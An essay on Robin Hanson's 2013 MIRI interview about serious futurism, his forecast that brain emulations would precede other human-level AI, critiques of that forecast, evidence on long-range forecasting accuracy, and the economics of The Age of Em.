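# Robin Hanson's 2013 interview on serious futurism and the forecast that brain emulations would come before other human-level AI

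## Why Hanson expected brain emulations first, 1994 to 2012

On 1 November 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an interview with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Hanson how anyone can study the long-term future rigorously. Hanson expected the first machines with human-level minds to be software copies of human brains, a scenario he had been writing about since 1994. At the time of the interview he was writing a book about the society those copies would form, published in 2016 as *The Age of Em*.

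A whole brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of one particular human brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as the original would. An em would be one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do about the full range of human mental work. The other route to AGI is to design or train the software directly, without copying anyone's brain, and the result is usually called de novo AGI. Hanson's em-first forecast was that ems would arrive before de novo AGI.

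That forecast tends to appear with two other claims, one about how many years each route will take and one about what would happen to wages, cities and politics if ems came first. Hanson could be right about the order and badly wrong about the dates, and his account of an em society could be sound even if ems never come first.

### Porting a mind without understanding it

Hanson was a programmer who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre, as he recalled in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The work left him with the impression that AI was very hard. He started from that impression when he argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) ("upload" is the older word for an em). In a footnote, he based it on his nine years of AI research and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

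Hanson argued that computers get cheaper whether or not anyone understands minds. If designing an intelligence from scratch is among the hardest design problems people will ever face, at some point computers will match the brain's raw power while nobody knows how to program them to think. He asked what else those computers could run.

Suppose neuroscientists can identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. Suppose they also have a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes state. Technicians could then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer that runs all the unit models together, connected as in the original brain, should respond to the world much as that person would.

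Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new machine by reproducing what each instruction did on the old one, without knowing how the program as a whole works. Hanson saw AI research as like rewriting the program from scratch, which requires understanding it. He thought good enough unit models must exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He allowed that the models might be hard to find.

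The 1994 essay describes what would follow if AI proved hard, and calls the scenario "rather likely". By June 2008, Hanson was making a forecast. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind. He thought two other routes were unlikely to succeed soon. One was to wait for hardware as fast as the brain and expect intelligence to follow shortly. The other was to type in common sense by hand, as the Cyc project in Texas had been doing for 23 years.

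### Three technologies and their trends

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) said that making an em requires three things. Builders need a great deal of fast, parallel computing and scans of brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution. They also need a model of every type of brain cell that captures how incoming signals turn into outgoing signals and into changes inside the cell.

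The em route appeals to a forecaster mainly because it doesn't require a theory of thought. Nobody knows how many more insights a theory of intelligence would take, but forecasters can extrapolate trends in the cost and speed of computing and scanning. Hanson did this in the *Spectrum* article and concluded that both would be good enough in "a few decades".

Cell models don't have a curve like that, and Hanson said they might well take longer. He was optimistic because neuroscientists already had adequate models of some neuronal components after only modest effort, and he saw no reason to expect the rest to be harder. He cited the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which had modelled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat's cortex, and a Stockholm team that had run a simulation of 8 million neurons. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, roughly 12,500 times as many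 as the Stockholm simulation.

So the trend argument is good for two of the inputs and thin for the third, which may be the one that sets the date. One can also doubt the inference from the finished models to the unfinished ones, since researchers have every reason to start with the cells that are easiest to study. (Expert estimates of the arrival date, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports them, now start in the mid-2040s.)

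The writer Tim Lee raised a different objection to the cell models in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, in January 2011. He argued that one computer can emulate another because engineers built the emulated machine to a specification that defines exactly which details matter. The brain evolved without a specification, so anyone modeling a neuron has to guess which details to drop, and small errors in each neuron could compound across the whole brain as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

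Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that brains, unlike weather, evolved to process signals, and that a signal processor can only work if its design shields those signals from the countless other things going on in the same matter. People still function after a knock on the head, or with a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal. He argued that a modeller can therefore ignore most of the physics and still capture the signals. Hanson added that 200,000 people already used artificial ears, and that an em only had to be economically useful, since the equivalent of a human brain on mild drugs could do most jobs.

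The drug example is good evidence that brains tolerate a fair amount of error, but it doesn't show that they tolerate every sort. A drug wears off, while a mistake in the model of a cell type would affect every cell of that type for as long as the em ran. The artificial ear is an odder choice, because it looks more like design than porting. Engineers worked out what signal the ear passes on and built something simpler that passes on a similar one, without copying an ear cell by cell. Lee noticed this tension and protested in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that Hanson had first promised a copy without understanding and now wanted to identify the brain's key signals, which takes understanding. Hanson answered that builders need a decent signal model of each cell type but don't need to understand anything above that level.

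### How far off was the other route?

Hanson's forecast that ems would come first depended both on ems being a few decades away and on de novo AGI taking longer. He had more than his own impression to support the second claim.

In 2012 Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, 21 years after presenting a similar one at the field's main conference. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% both true and salient. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem. He guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it stood at the start of that period to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and he kept asking researchers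 he met how far their own subfields had come.

If 20 years of progress covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.10 = 200 years. If it covers 5%, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those years had already passed, so 180 to 380 remained in 2012. Hanson's own estimate was looser, at least a century and perhaps a great many centuries at current rates. He called this an outside view calculation, meaning that it forecasts from how similar work has gone in the past and ignores the details of any particular plan for building AGI.

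AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers Hanson had collected by 2017. The selection here adds how many years the whole distance would take at each pace.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 400 years |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 years |
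| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 100 years |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | About 1% | Not given | About 2,000 years |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 years |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
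| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 200 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 4,000 years |

The implied totals range from a century to several millennia, so averaging them is questionable. If AGI has to do everything people do, its arrival date depends on the slowest subfield rather than the average.

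The estimate of two to four centuries assumes a constant pace. If each twenty-year period instead covered twice as much ground as the one before, a field that covered 10% of the distance in the first period would reach 30% after 40 years, 70% after 60 and the full distance after about 68. A field that covered 5% in the first period would take about 86 years. Doubling every two decades is a modest acceleration by the standards of computing. Hanson knew that acceleration mattered, so he asked about it each time. The early answers supported a constant pace, but Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who answered in 2015 and 2016, all reported a speed-up within the previous five years or less.

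J. Storrs Hall, who had written the book *Beyond AI*, thought a jump in pace was likely. In *The coming AI phase change* (2016), he pointed out that aviation attracted almost no money before 1910 and boomed once people saw that aeroplanes worked. He expected AI to do the same when it began to work. Hanson generally answered such arguments by saying that doubling the number of researchers may double the number of papers without doubling useful progress, since most innovation comes from outside formal research. Hall accepted the point about papers but replied that AI was moving into industry, where people care more about results.

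Hall also told a story that bears on whether experts can judge the distance at all. In March 2004 the best driverless vehicle in a desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, managed 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a course of more than 131 miles. Shortly afterwards, an AI researcher told Hall that the winners had merely found new ways to combine existing techniques. Someone who measures progress by new ideas would have seen almost no progress in that year and a half. Hanson did take one precaution, asking about each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine the field around its successes. But this leaves out progress on problems that no one had thought to name twenty years earlier.

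Hanson's sample was also small, and one review of AI forecasts, by Coefficient Giving, describes it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Researchers who name a date directly tend to say thirty or forty years, and Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, asked how the same profession could give both those answers and the ones Hanson got. One of her possible explanations was that his small sample may have happened to include people who work in slow subfields or are hard to impress. The disagreement interested forecasters enough that AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put Hanson's question to a larger group, alongside direct questions about dates.

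Another problem is that Hanson dated the two routes differently. He dated ems by extending hardware trends and AGI by asking practitioners how far they had come, and those methods could easily disagree about the same technology. A fairer test would have put the twenty-year question to people who model brain cells. The closest answer in the survey came from Timothy Meese, who studies early visual processing in humans. He estimated that his field had come about 5% of the way in twenty years and said progress was slowing. Hanson could fairly reply that an em builder needs models of cells but not a theory of vision. Still, Meese's answer is a hint that progress in brain science might not have looked any faster than in AI if its researchers had been asked the same question.

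### Birds, aeroplanes and half-finished brains

If the em project goes well, laboratories will have models of many cell types, scans of brain regions and perhaps working simulations of small animals long before anyone emulates a whole human brain. Somebody might use the principles learned from this work to build brain-inspired de novo AGI before the first em is finished. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats this as close to unavoidable, because nobody can produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones that AI researchers can use.

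Flight is the standard analogy. A forecaster in 1900 might have asked whether the first flying machine would flap like a bird, and *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* observes that what people learned from birds could help them build a fixed-wing aircraft, which is much simpler than a mechanical bird. In a 2007 mailing-list thread, *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, a participant asked for one case where someone had first reproduced a biological effect by copying its low-level parts without understanding how they produced it. The defender of emulation in that thread knew of no important case but offered non-biological examples: people record music without a theory of music, port software, and reverse-engineer devices they only partly understand.

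Hanson replies to the objection by arguing that the em project yields the wrong sort of knowledge for an AI designer. Someone could know how every cell type turns input into output and still understand very little about why billions of such cells, connected in a certain way, can plan a holiday. Hanson repeated the point years later to the journalist John Horgan. According to Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that an em builder has to know how each cell type processes signals but doesn't need to know why that works at higher levels.

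I see the disagreement as one about what intelligence is made of, but that description is too vague without Hanson's own words about tools.

In 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, in a series of blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson wrote there that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. If minds are like that, no laboratory will find a compact principle in a half-finished brain emulation, and copying the whole brain is easier. Flight did depend on a compact principle. According to Hall, the Wright brothers succeeded because they saw that the real problem was balance and control, and other builders soon replaced their particular solution with a better one. The bird analogy assumes that thinking also depends on a compact principle, and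 in 2012 neither side could show whether it did.

The debate turned to ems on 22 November 2008, when Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom". He called them "bots" in the post but suggested "ems" in the comments, and Yudkowsky adopted the word. Hanson said the post assumed ems without other forms of machine intelligence, and he put off discussing how likely that was. Two of the replies are still relevant to which would arrive first.

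Yudkowsky's objection concerned cost. Hanson expected the first ems to be very expensive and expected builders to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, trying one shortcut after another and checking that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He said that claiming to make an emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it works was much stronger than claiming to emulate the whole bird. Hanson answered that the first em would probably copy far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would come from leaving out the excess. That is plausible for the first savings but less so the further the cost has to fall, and ems have to be cheap before they can replace many workers.

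Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, asked how long emulations would keep their lead. Hanson had written, based on his own experience in AI, that improving on the design of minds would be very hard, though a rich em economy might manage it. Shulman asked him to imagine a million copies of AI researchers running as ems, each a thousand times faster than a human. In one calendar month they would do a billion months of work, or about 83 million years. They could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work. Shulman questioned whether they would really fail to write a superhuman AI by hand.

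Shulman's own post set out the dynamics for research on ems. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years, *h* the computing hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

because more knowledge makes ems cheaper to run and so puts more of them to work. In the simplest case *e* rises in proportion to *s*, say *e* = *ks*, and knowledge doubles every ln 2 / (*hk*) years. A project that gets hold of ten times the hardware then doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. Shulman stressed that steady doubling requires just the right relation between *e* and *s*; with weaker returns progress slows to a crawl, and with stronger ones it explodes.

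This suggests that even if ems come before de novo AGI, they could be followed by it within a short calendar time. Hanson allowed for this in 1994, when he wrote that human-level AI might eventually end the upload era, but that the era could still last a long time for the uploads living through it. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, Shulman's month would feel like 83 years.

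## The November 2013 interview and its method for studying the future

In MIRI's *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism* (2013), Hanson and Muehlhauser discuss whether and how anyone can know such things as when ems will arrive and whether they will come before de novo AGI. By November 2013 Hanson had been writing about ems for nineteen years, but in the interview he does not argue for them, give a date for them, or say whether they will come first. The biographical note at the top mentions his book in progress, and late in the conversation he refers to "my particular scenario" and to people who have read his draft.

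Muehlhauser asked because MIRI hoped to find and train two kinds of experts, which he had described in an earlier MIRI post, *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*. Some would do the mathematics of trustworthy AI. Others, the "AGI impact experts", would predict how the technology would develop and affect society, and work out which actions could improve the outcome. He wanted people who met the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's strict definition of expertise, reliably superior performance on representative tasks. Highly rated chess players meet it because they pick better moves, but stock pickers and forecasters often do no better than novices despite having their peers' respect.

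Muehlhauser admitted in the post that nobody had found a reliable method for long-term technology forecasting. Good forecasters seem to need regular feedback, and a forecast about 2050 doesn't give them any for decades. So he asked Hanson whether humanity could develop experts in long-term forecasting, and whether society would recognise them if it did.

### Learning about the future and getting credit for it

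Hanson thought the easiest part was whether a person can acquire the expertise at all, and he said they can. He rejected the idea, which he associated with followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, that one scientific method works on a limited range of topics and everything else is opinion. He said there are very few topics on which you can't learn more by sitting down and working. He said you do this by finding neighbouring topics that people already know something about, learning as much of that as you can, and connecting it to your own topic.

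He was more pessimistic about institutions. He thought universities and the media mostly certify people as impressive, and that an important topic can be a poor one for impressing people. Historians can show their command of documents and artefacts, but people who study the future have nothing similar to show, and the future arrives too late for them to gain much from having been right. People also place hopes in the future that nobody can prove wrong in advance.

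Hanson's answer is awkward for MIRI because Muehlhauser wanted people who demonstrably perform better, while Hanson described people who work hard and know a lot. Hanson offered no test for telling which diligent forecasters are right.

Muehlhauser then guessed that long-range forecasting might be dismissed both by people trained to look for falsifiable hypotheses and by risk analysts who think some things are too uncertain to be given a probability. He was more willing to try it because he was a Bayesian, someone who assigns probabilities to any uncertain claim. Hanson found the whole framing too academic. He said that people can't insist on falsification when they have to guess where a market will go in a few years to run a business, or what a grandfather was doing to trace a family's history.

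Hanson said there were no shortcuts in training. Becoming the best at something takes a large part of a life, and no one can know twenty fields as well as the specialists do. People who study the future therefore have to divide the work, and he borrowed a rule from software for splitting it where the two sides depend on each other least. One group could predict when certain devices will be available, at what cost and with what capabilities, and another could work out what those predictions mean for the rest of society. For batteries, the first group needs to know the chemistry and how other technologies have developed, including how common false starts are, while the second needs to know how societies work. Both groups also have to study the interface between them, such as which of the numbers are uncertain and what people tend to lie about.

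Hanson wished that futurism were as specialised as history. But because so few people worked in it, he expected it to be more like a startup, where everyone has to do several jobs and change goals often.

Muehlhauser used "serious futurism" to mean attempts to figure out what will happen, as opposed to morality tales and hype. Hanson compared it to the academic study of sex and of aliens. Both subjects had always fascinated the public, but academics had long avoided them, so the first scholars to study them needed to look different from the enthusiasts. Researchers on aliens became respectable by pointing radio telescopes at the sky and doing difficult signal processing, but they had to leave out every other question about aliens. Hanson thought academic futurists were making a similar trade-off, since many of them extrapolate data series and won't discuss anything that lacks one.

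Hanson's own strategy was to analyse one scenario using detailed social science that most people don't know, so that other social scientists would recognise the work as professional. He called this risky and said he had no strong reason to expect it to succeed. The strategy is meant to get the work taken seriously, but colleagues who recognise the concepts may still have no idea whether the conclusions are true.

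The last question concerned the scientist Vaclav Smil, who had written in *Global Catastrophes and Trends* that we have "no rational way to assess the risks" of superior machines. Smil asked whether the chance of self-replicating robots taking over by 2025 was 75% or 0.75%. Hanson, who had trained as a physicist, recalled that physicists tended to think social science was impossible, partly because they had probably tried it for an hour and got nowhere. He said you would have to know all the methods and have tried them for a while before you could declare with authority that nobody can learn anything about a topic. That is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but Hanson didn't give the probability Smil had asked for.

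### An engineer, an economist and the price of an em

A conditional forecast avoids Smil's question because it describes what would follow if ems arrived, without estimating how likely that is. As an example of Hanson's division of labour, suppose an engineer gives an economist two numbers about ems. The first is *c*, the cost of running an em for one subjective hour (an hour as the em experiences it). The second is the em's speed relative to a human.

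The economist also assumes that an em does as much in a subjective hour as the person it copies, that anyone with the money can make another copy, and that many hardware owners compete. If the hourly wage *w* for some job is above *c*, an owner can run one more copy and keep *w* − *c*. Owners therefore add copies until the wage falls to *c*. Humans who want the same job then have to accept *c* as well.

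The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) provides a crowd estimate to use for *c*. The 41 people who answered estimated that an hour of the first em would cost $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. Suppose the engineer also expects this cost to halve every two years. The table shows the time until an em can compete for a job that pays $20 an hour.

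| Cost of an hour for the first em | Cost of a 2,000-hour working year | Years until an hour costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $138 | $276,000 | About 6 |
| $7,620 | $15.2 million | About 17 |
| $381,000 | $762 million | About 28 |

Under the middle estimate, the first em would hardly affect wages, because few people earn $15 million a year. Most workers would have more than a decade of warning.

A faster em doesn't necessarily earn a higher wage per subjective hour. If a computer that is 1,000 times as fast costs 1,000 times as much to run, an em on it costs the same per subjective hour, and its wage stays at *c*. But the em finishes a 2,000-hour working year in two hours.

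Because of the interface, the economist never had to ask how a neuron works, and other researchers can improve the engineer's side separately. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did some of this work by building a Monte Carlo model of emulation development, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs (Sandberg 2014).

But the engineer's and the economist's parts of the forecast partly depend on each other. If Yudkowsky was right that making ems much cheaper takes enough understanding to write an AI from scratch, an engineer who predicts a falling *c* must also predict AI that would compete with ems, and the economist has left that competitor out of the labour market. A minimum wage that covered ems would also change the result, and engineers can't forecast that.

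### Can anyone check such a forecast before it comes due?

The best defence of this sort of analysis is that critics can find mistakes in it before ems exist. Anyone who doubts that costs will halve every two years can put in a different number and get a different answer. MIRI's post on impact experts made a related recommendation, from the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, to split a forecast into many parts because some may provide feedback early.

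Some errors show up in the probabilities themselves. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years and expects the risk to stay constant should give it a 41% chance over 25 years. If the same forecaster says 12% for the 25 years, a reader can point out the inconsistency without waiting to see what happens.

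Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. Grind is easier to predict, and Muehlhauser's post suggested that brain emulation may be mostly grind while AI needs insight. If so, forecasters can say more about ems, which is a good reason to study them but a weaker reason to expect them first, since AI could still arrive early as easily as late.

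After Hanson's book appeared, the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out a limit of step-by-step checking. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that there is no standard academic theory of that. Caplan expected buyers to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make "at least 90%" of Hanson's details wrong. He put Hanson at about the 20th percentile of social science professors for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

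Caplan's percentages are only guesses about a world that doesn't exist, but I think the structural point holds. A hundred conclusions drawn from one premise all depend on it, so if the premise is false, most of them can be wrong together, even if a reader has checked every inference and found no errors.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser later looked for evidence on whether forecasts of ten years or more tend to come true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that he searched for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts. He also commissioned a new study, but found it difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

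Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which leaves unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Even with precise forecasts, the forecasters had seldom stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one connected with the best-known forecasting exercises had ever checked the results.

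So in 2019 there was little evidence on whether long-range forecasting works. Muehlhauser noted that some 25-year forecasts from a project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock would soon come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), and in the acknowledgements they credited Muehlhauser with prodding them into writing it.

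In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer forecasting periods on the topics where expertise hadn't helped even in the short run.

The nuclear result supports Hanson's claim that people can learn about the future by studying a subject, but the evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's faults. They also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories and found that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They had deliberately chosen things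 that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. The first em would be much harder to forecast because it would be a single event with no earlier cases to count.

A newer test covers AI over a shorter period. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and others "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

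Both groups underestimated AI. Three questions were about language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. These forecasts covered about three years and came from people with good records, so slow feedback can't be the only reason AI is hard to forecast.

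### Few AI researchers were thinking about ems

Hanson's forecast was a minority view at the time of the interview, though the size of that minority depends on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick several approaches, and 29% ticked whole brain emulation, compared with 47.9% for cognitive science and 39.6% for artificial neural networks.

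Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors replied, and none of them chose emulation, compared with 46% of the 72 respondents who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford. These numbers are small, since 46% of 72 is about 33 people. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted the conferences, and Hanson was a research associate there, so emulation did best among people who were in Hanson's own circles.

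Respondents also weren't asked what would come first. Someone could tick emulation because they thought partial brain models would help AI designers, which is close to the opposite of Hanson's view. The replies about dates are more informative. The top authors' median answer was an even chance of such machines existing by 2050. Hanson expected de novo AGI much later than that, so he disagreed with them about both routes.

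In an earlier poll, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at another Oxford conference how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, eight chose emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology and 12 chose something completely artificial. With so few replies, that is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Even in this sympathetic audience, about three quarters expected something other than an emulation.

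Even a researcher working on the em technologies themselves expected slow progress. In 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who built machines for imaging brain tissue and ran the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains. Hayworth wanted emulation to happen and was sure it could, but in MIRI's *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* he called the goal "almost unimaginably difficult" and said it was ludicrous to expect significant progress towards it within a decade or two.

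Hayworth explained that electron microscopes could image brain tissue faster and faster, but software could not reliably follow each nerve fibre through the images, so people had to correct the tracing by hand. According to a 2013 review he quoted, each planned project would take several hundred thousand hours of manual labour. The staining methods also worked only on slabs of tissue thinner than 200 microns, about a fifth of a millimetre. He proposed a project for the next ten years in which researchers would preserve and stain an entire mouse brain, cut it into tiny cubes without losing any tissue, and image large regions of it with hundreds of microscopes, each of which cost more than a million dollars at the time.

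Hayworth also doubted that anyone would emulate a mind without understanding it. He agreed that this was possible in principle, but he expected neuroscientists to understand the brain deeply well before they could scan and run a human one. His example was the cells that limit how many neurons in the cortex are active at once. Someone building an emulation who knew what these cells do could leave them out and have the software enforce the limit directly. He said the experiments needed to justify such shortcuts are much simpler than emulation itself.

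This is a problem for the em-first forecast even if Hayworth's dates are too pessimistic, because AI designers could use that understanding before anyone had finished an em.

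## From the interview to The Age of Em, 2013 to 2019

Hanson had developed much of his em scenario a year before the interview. In his talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, he assumed that ems existed and used ordinary economics to work out what their world would be like. He declined to discuss whether ems are possible, when they might arrive or whether they would be conscious.

Hanson sorted his conclusions by how much each one assumes. Any big, rich future will probably have larger organisations and more specialised jobs. If factories can also make machines that do most of what people do at work, wages fall and the economy grows much faster, however the machines work. Only the remaining conclusions assume that the machines are ems. Ems would remember being human, so they would argue, gossip and fall in love. Firms would copy the best workers they could find, and Hanson guessed that most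 of a population of trillions might be copies of about 300 people.

Some of the stranger conclusions rest on few assumptions. In a firm of 341 people where every boss manages four others, the top 21 people all manage other bosses and spend most of their time in meetings. One em running at 21 times normal speed could do all 21 jobs with far fewer meetings, so Hanson expected em firms to grow larger than human ones.

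The 2016 book kept this scenario and covered many more topics. It also made a forecast, which the talk had avoided. In the *Introduction*, Hanson guesses that the next change on the scale of farming or industry will come from machines that can replace human workers wholesale. He also guesses that the first of these machines will be ems, "within roughly a century or so". In the rest of the book, he forecasts what would follow if the second guess is right.

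Hanson held many other factors fixed to get definite answers. *The Age of Em* assumes competitive markets with little regulation. It also assumes people can copy ems and run them at different speeds but can't usefully redesign them beyond a few tweaks, because brains remain poorly understood. According to the book's online summary, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive.

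Hanson explained some of these choices to the writer Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He said he studied the era after it had settled down because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition. Where nobody knows why a present-day practice exists, he assumed it would continue. For example, he assumed ems would swear because people do. He compared making simplifying assumptions to looking for your keys under the lamppost.

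The most important assumption is that nobody can redesign an em, because it keeps ems human enough for today's social science to apply to them. If ems could soon analyze and improve their own minds, as Shulman had suggested in 2008, most of the book would describe a very short period.

### Why humans would have to live on their savings

Because hardware owners can always run another copy of an em, wages fall to about the cost of running one, and they keep falling as hardware gets cheaper.

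The economy can grow even as wages fall. In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that growth today is slow because factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make workers quickly, and a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. If factories can make workers too, the number of workers rises faster than the wage falls, and total output grows.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib (2016), doubted that the supply of ems would grow like this. In the classic account of subsistence wages, people have children because they want sex and families, whatever that does to wages. Woolsey asked who would want ever more ems. In Hanson's scenario, hardware owners would, because they earn the difference between an em's wage and its running cost. That motive disappears once the wage falls to the running cost, as Hanson argues it will.

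A wage that low won't cover a human's food and rent. Humans can still own shares, land and buildings, and Hanson expected these to grow with the economy. Suppose a household has savings *K*, spends *s* a month and earns a monthly return *g*. Its savings last indefinitely if

*gK* ≥ *s*

If the economy doubles every month and savings grow at the same rate, *g* is 1, so the household needs only one month's spending in the bank. A household that spends $3,000 a month would have about $4.1 million after a year if it started with $4,000, but would run out of money in the second month if it started with $2,000.

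Two households that lose their wages on the same day can end up one rich and the other destitute because of a $2,000 difference in savings. Hanson allowed for this when he told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that humans would be rich "collectively". He thought the em revolution could take as little as five years once it began, and he advised making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance.

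### Speed, growth and the length of the era

Hanson told Klein that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Running an em faster adds little to the cost of each subjective hour. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that ems who often talk to each other would want to run at similar speeds, and that communication delays limit how fast they can usefully run.

According to the 2012 talk, ems at 16 times human speed could meet in virtual reality across 1,000 kilometres without noticing a delay, and ems at 256 times across about 60 kilometres. The distance is inversely proportional to speed, so it would be about 15 kilometres, the size of a city, at 1,000 times human speed and about 15 metres at a million times. Hanson estimated that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, within a factor of four (250 to 4,000 times).

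He had two arguments for an economy that doubles about once a month. In one, which Scott Alexander quotes from the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to their own. With further innovation, Hanson thought, the economy might double every "year, month, week, or day".

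The other argument was historical. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and 67 with industry. If it speeds up by a similar factor again, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. A month is within that range, but two earlier speedups are weak evidence of a trend.

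Hanson expected the em era to last a year or two of clock time, partly because he expected other AI to catch up. On Overcoming Bias, he assumed that ordinary AI software still needed three centuries, or 20 doublings of the economy at today's growth rate. If ems arrive halfway through, the remaining ten doublings take ten months, because the em economy doubles every month. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a year or two as one or two millennia, and each monthly doubling as about a human lifetime.

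This calculation depends heavily on how far AI has come by the time ems arrive. If software were already 90% of the way to human level, only two doublings would remain, and the era might be over in two months. The estimate of the era's length therefore rests partly on Hanson's informal survey of AI researchers, even though the book treats what happens after ems arrive as a separate question from what comes first.

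### How likely did Hanson think it was?

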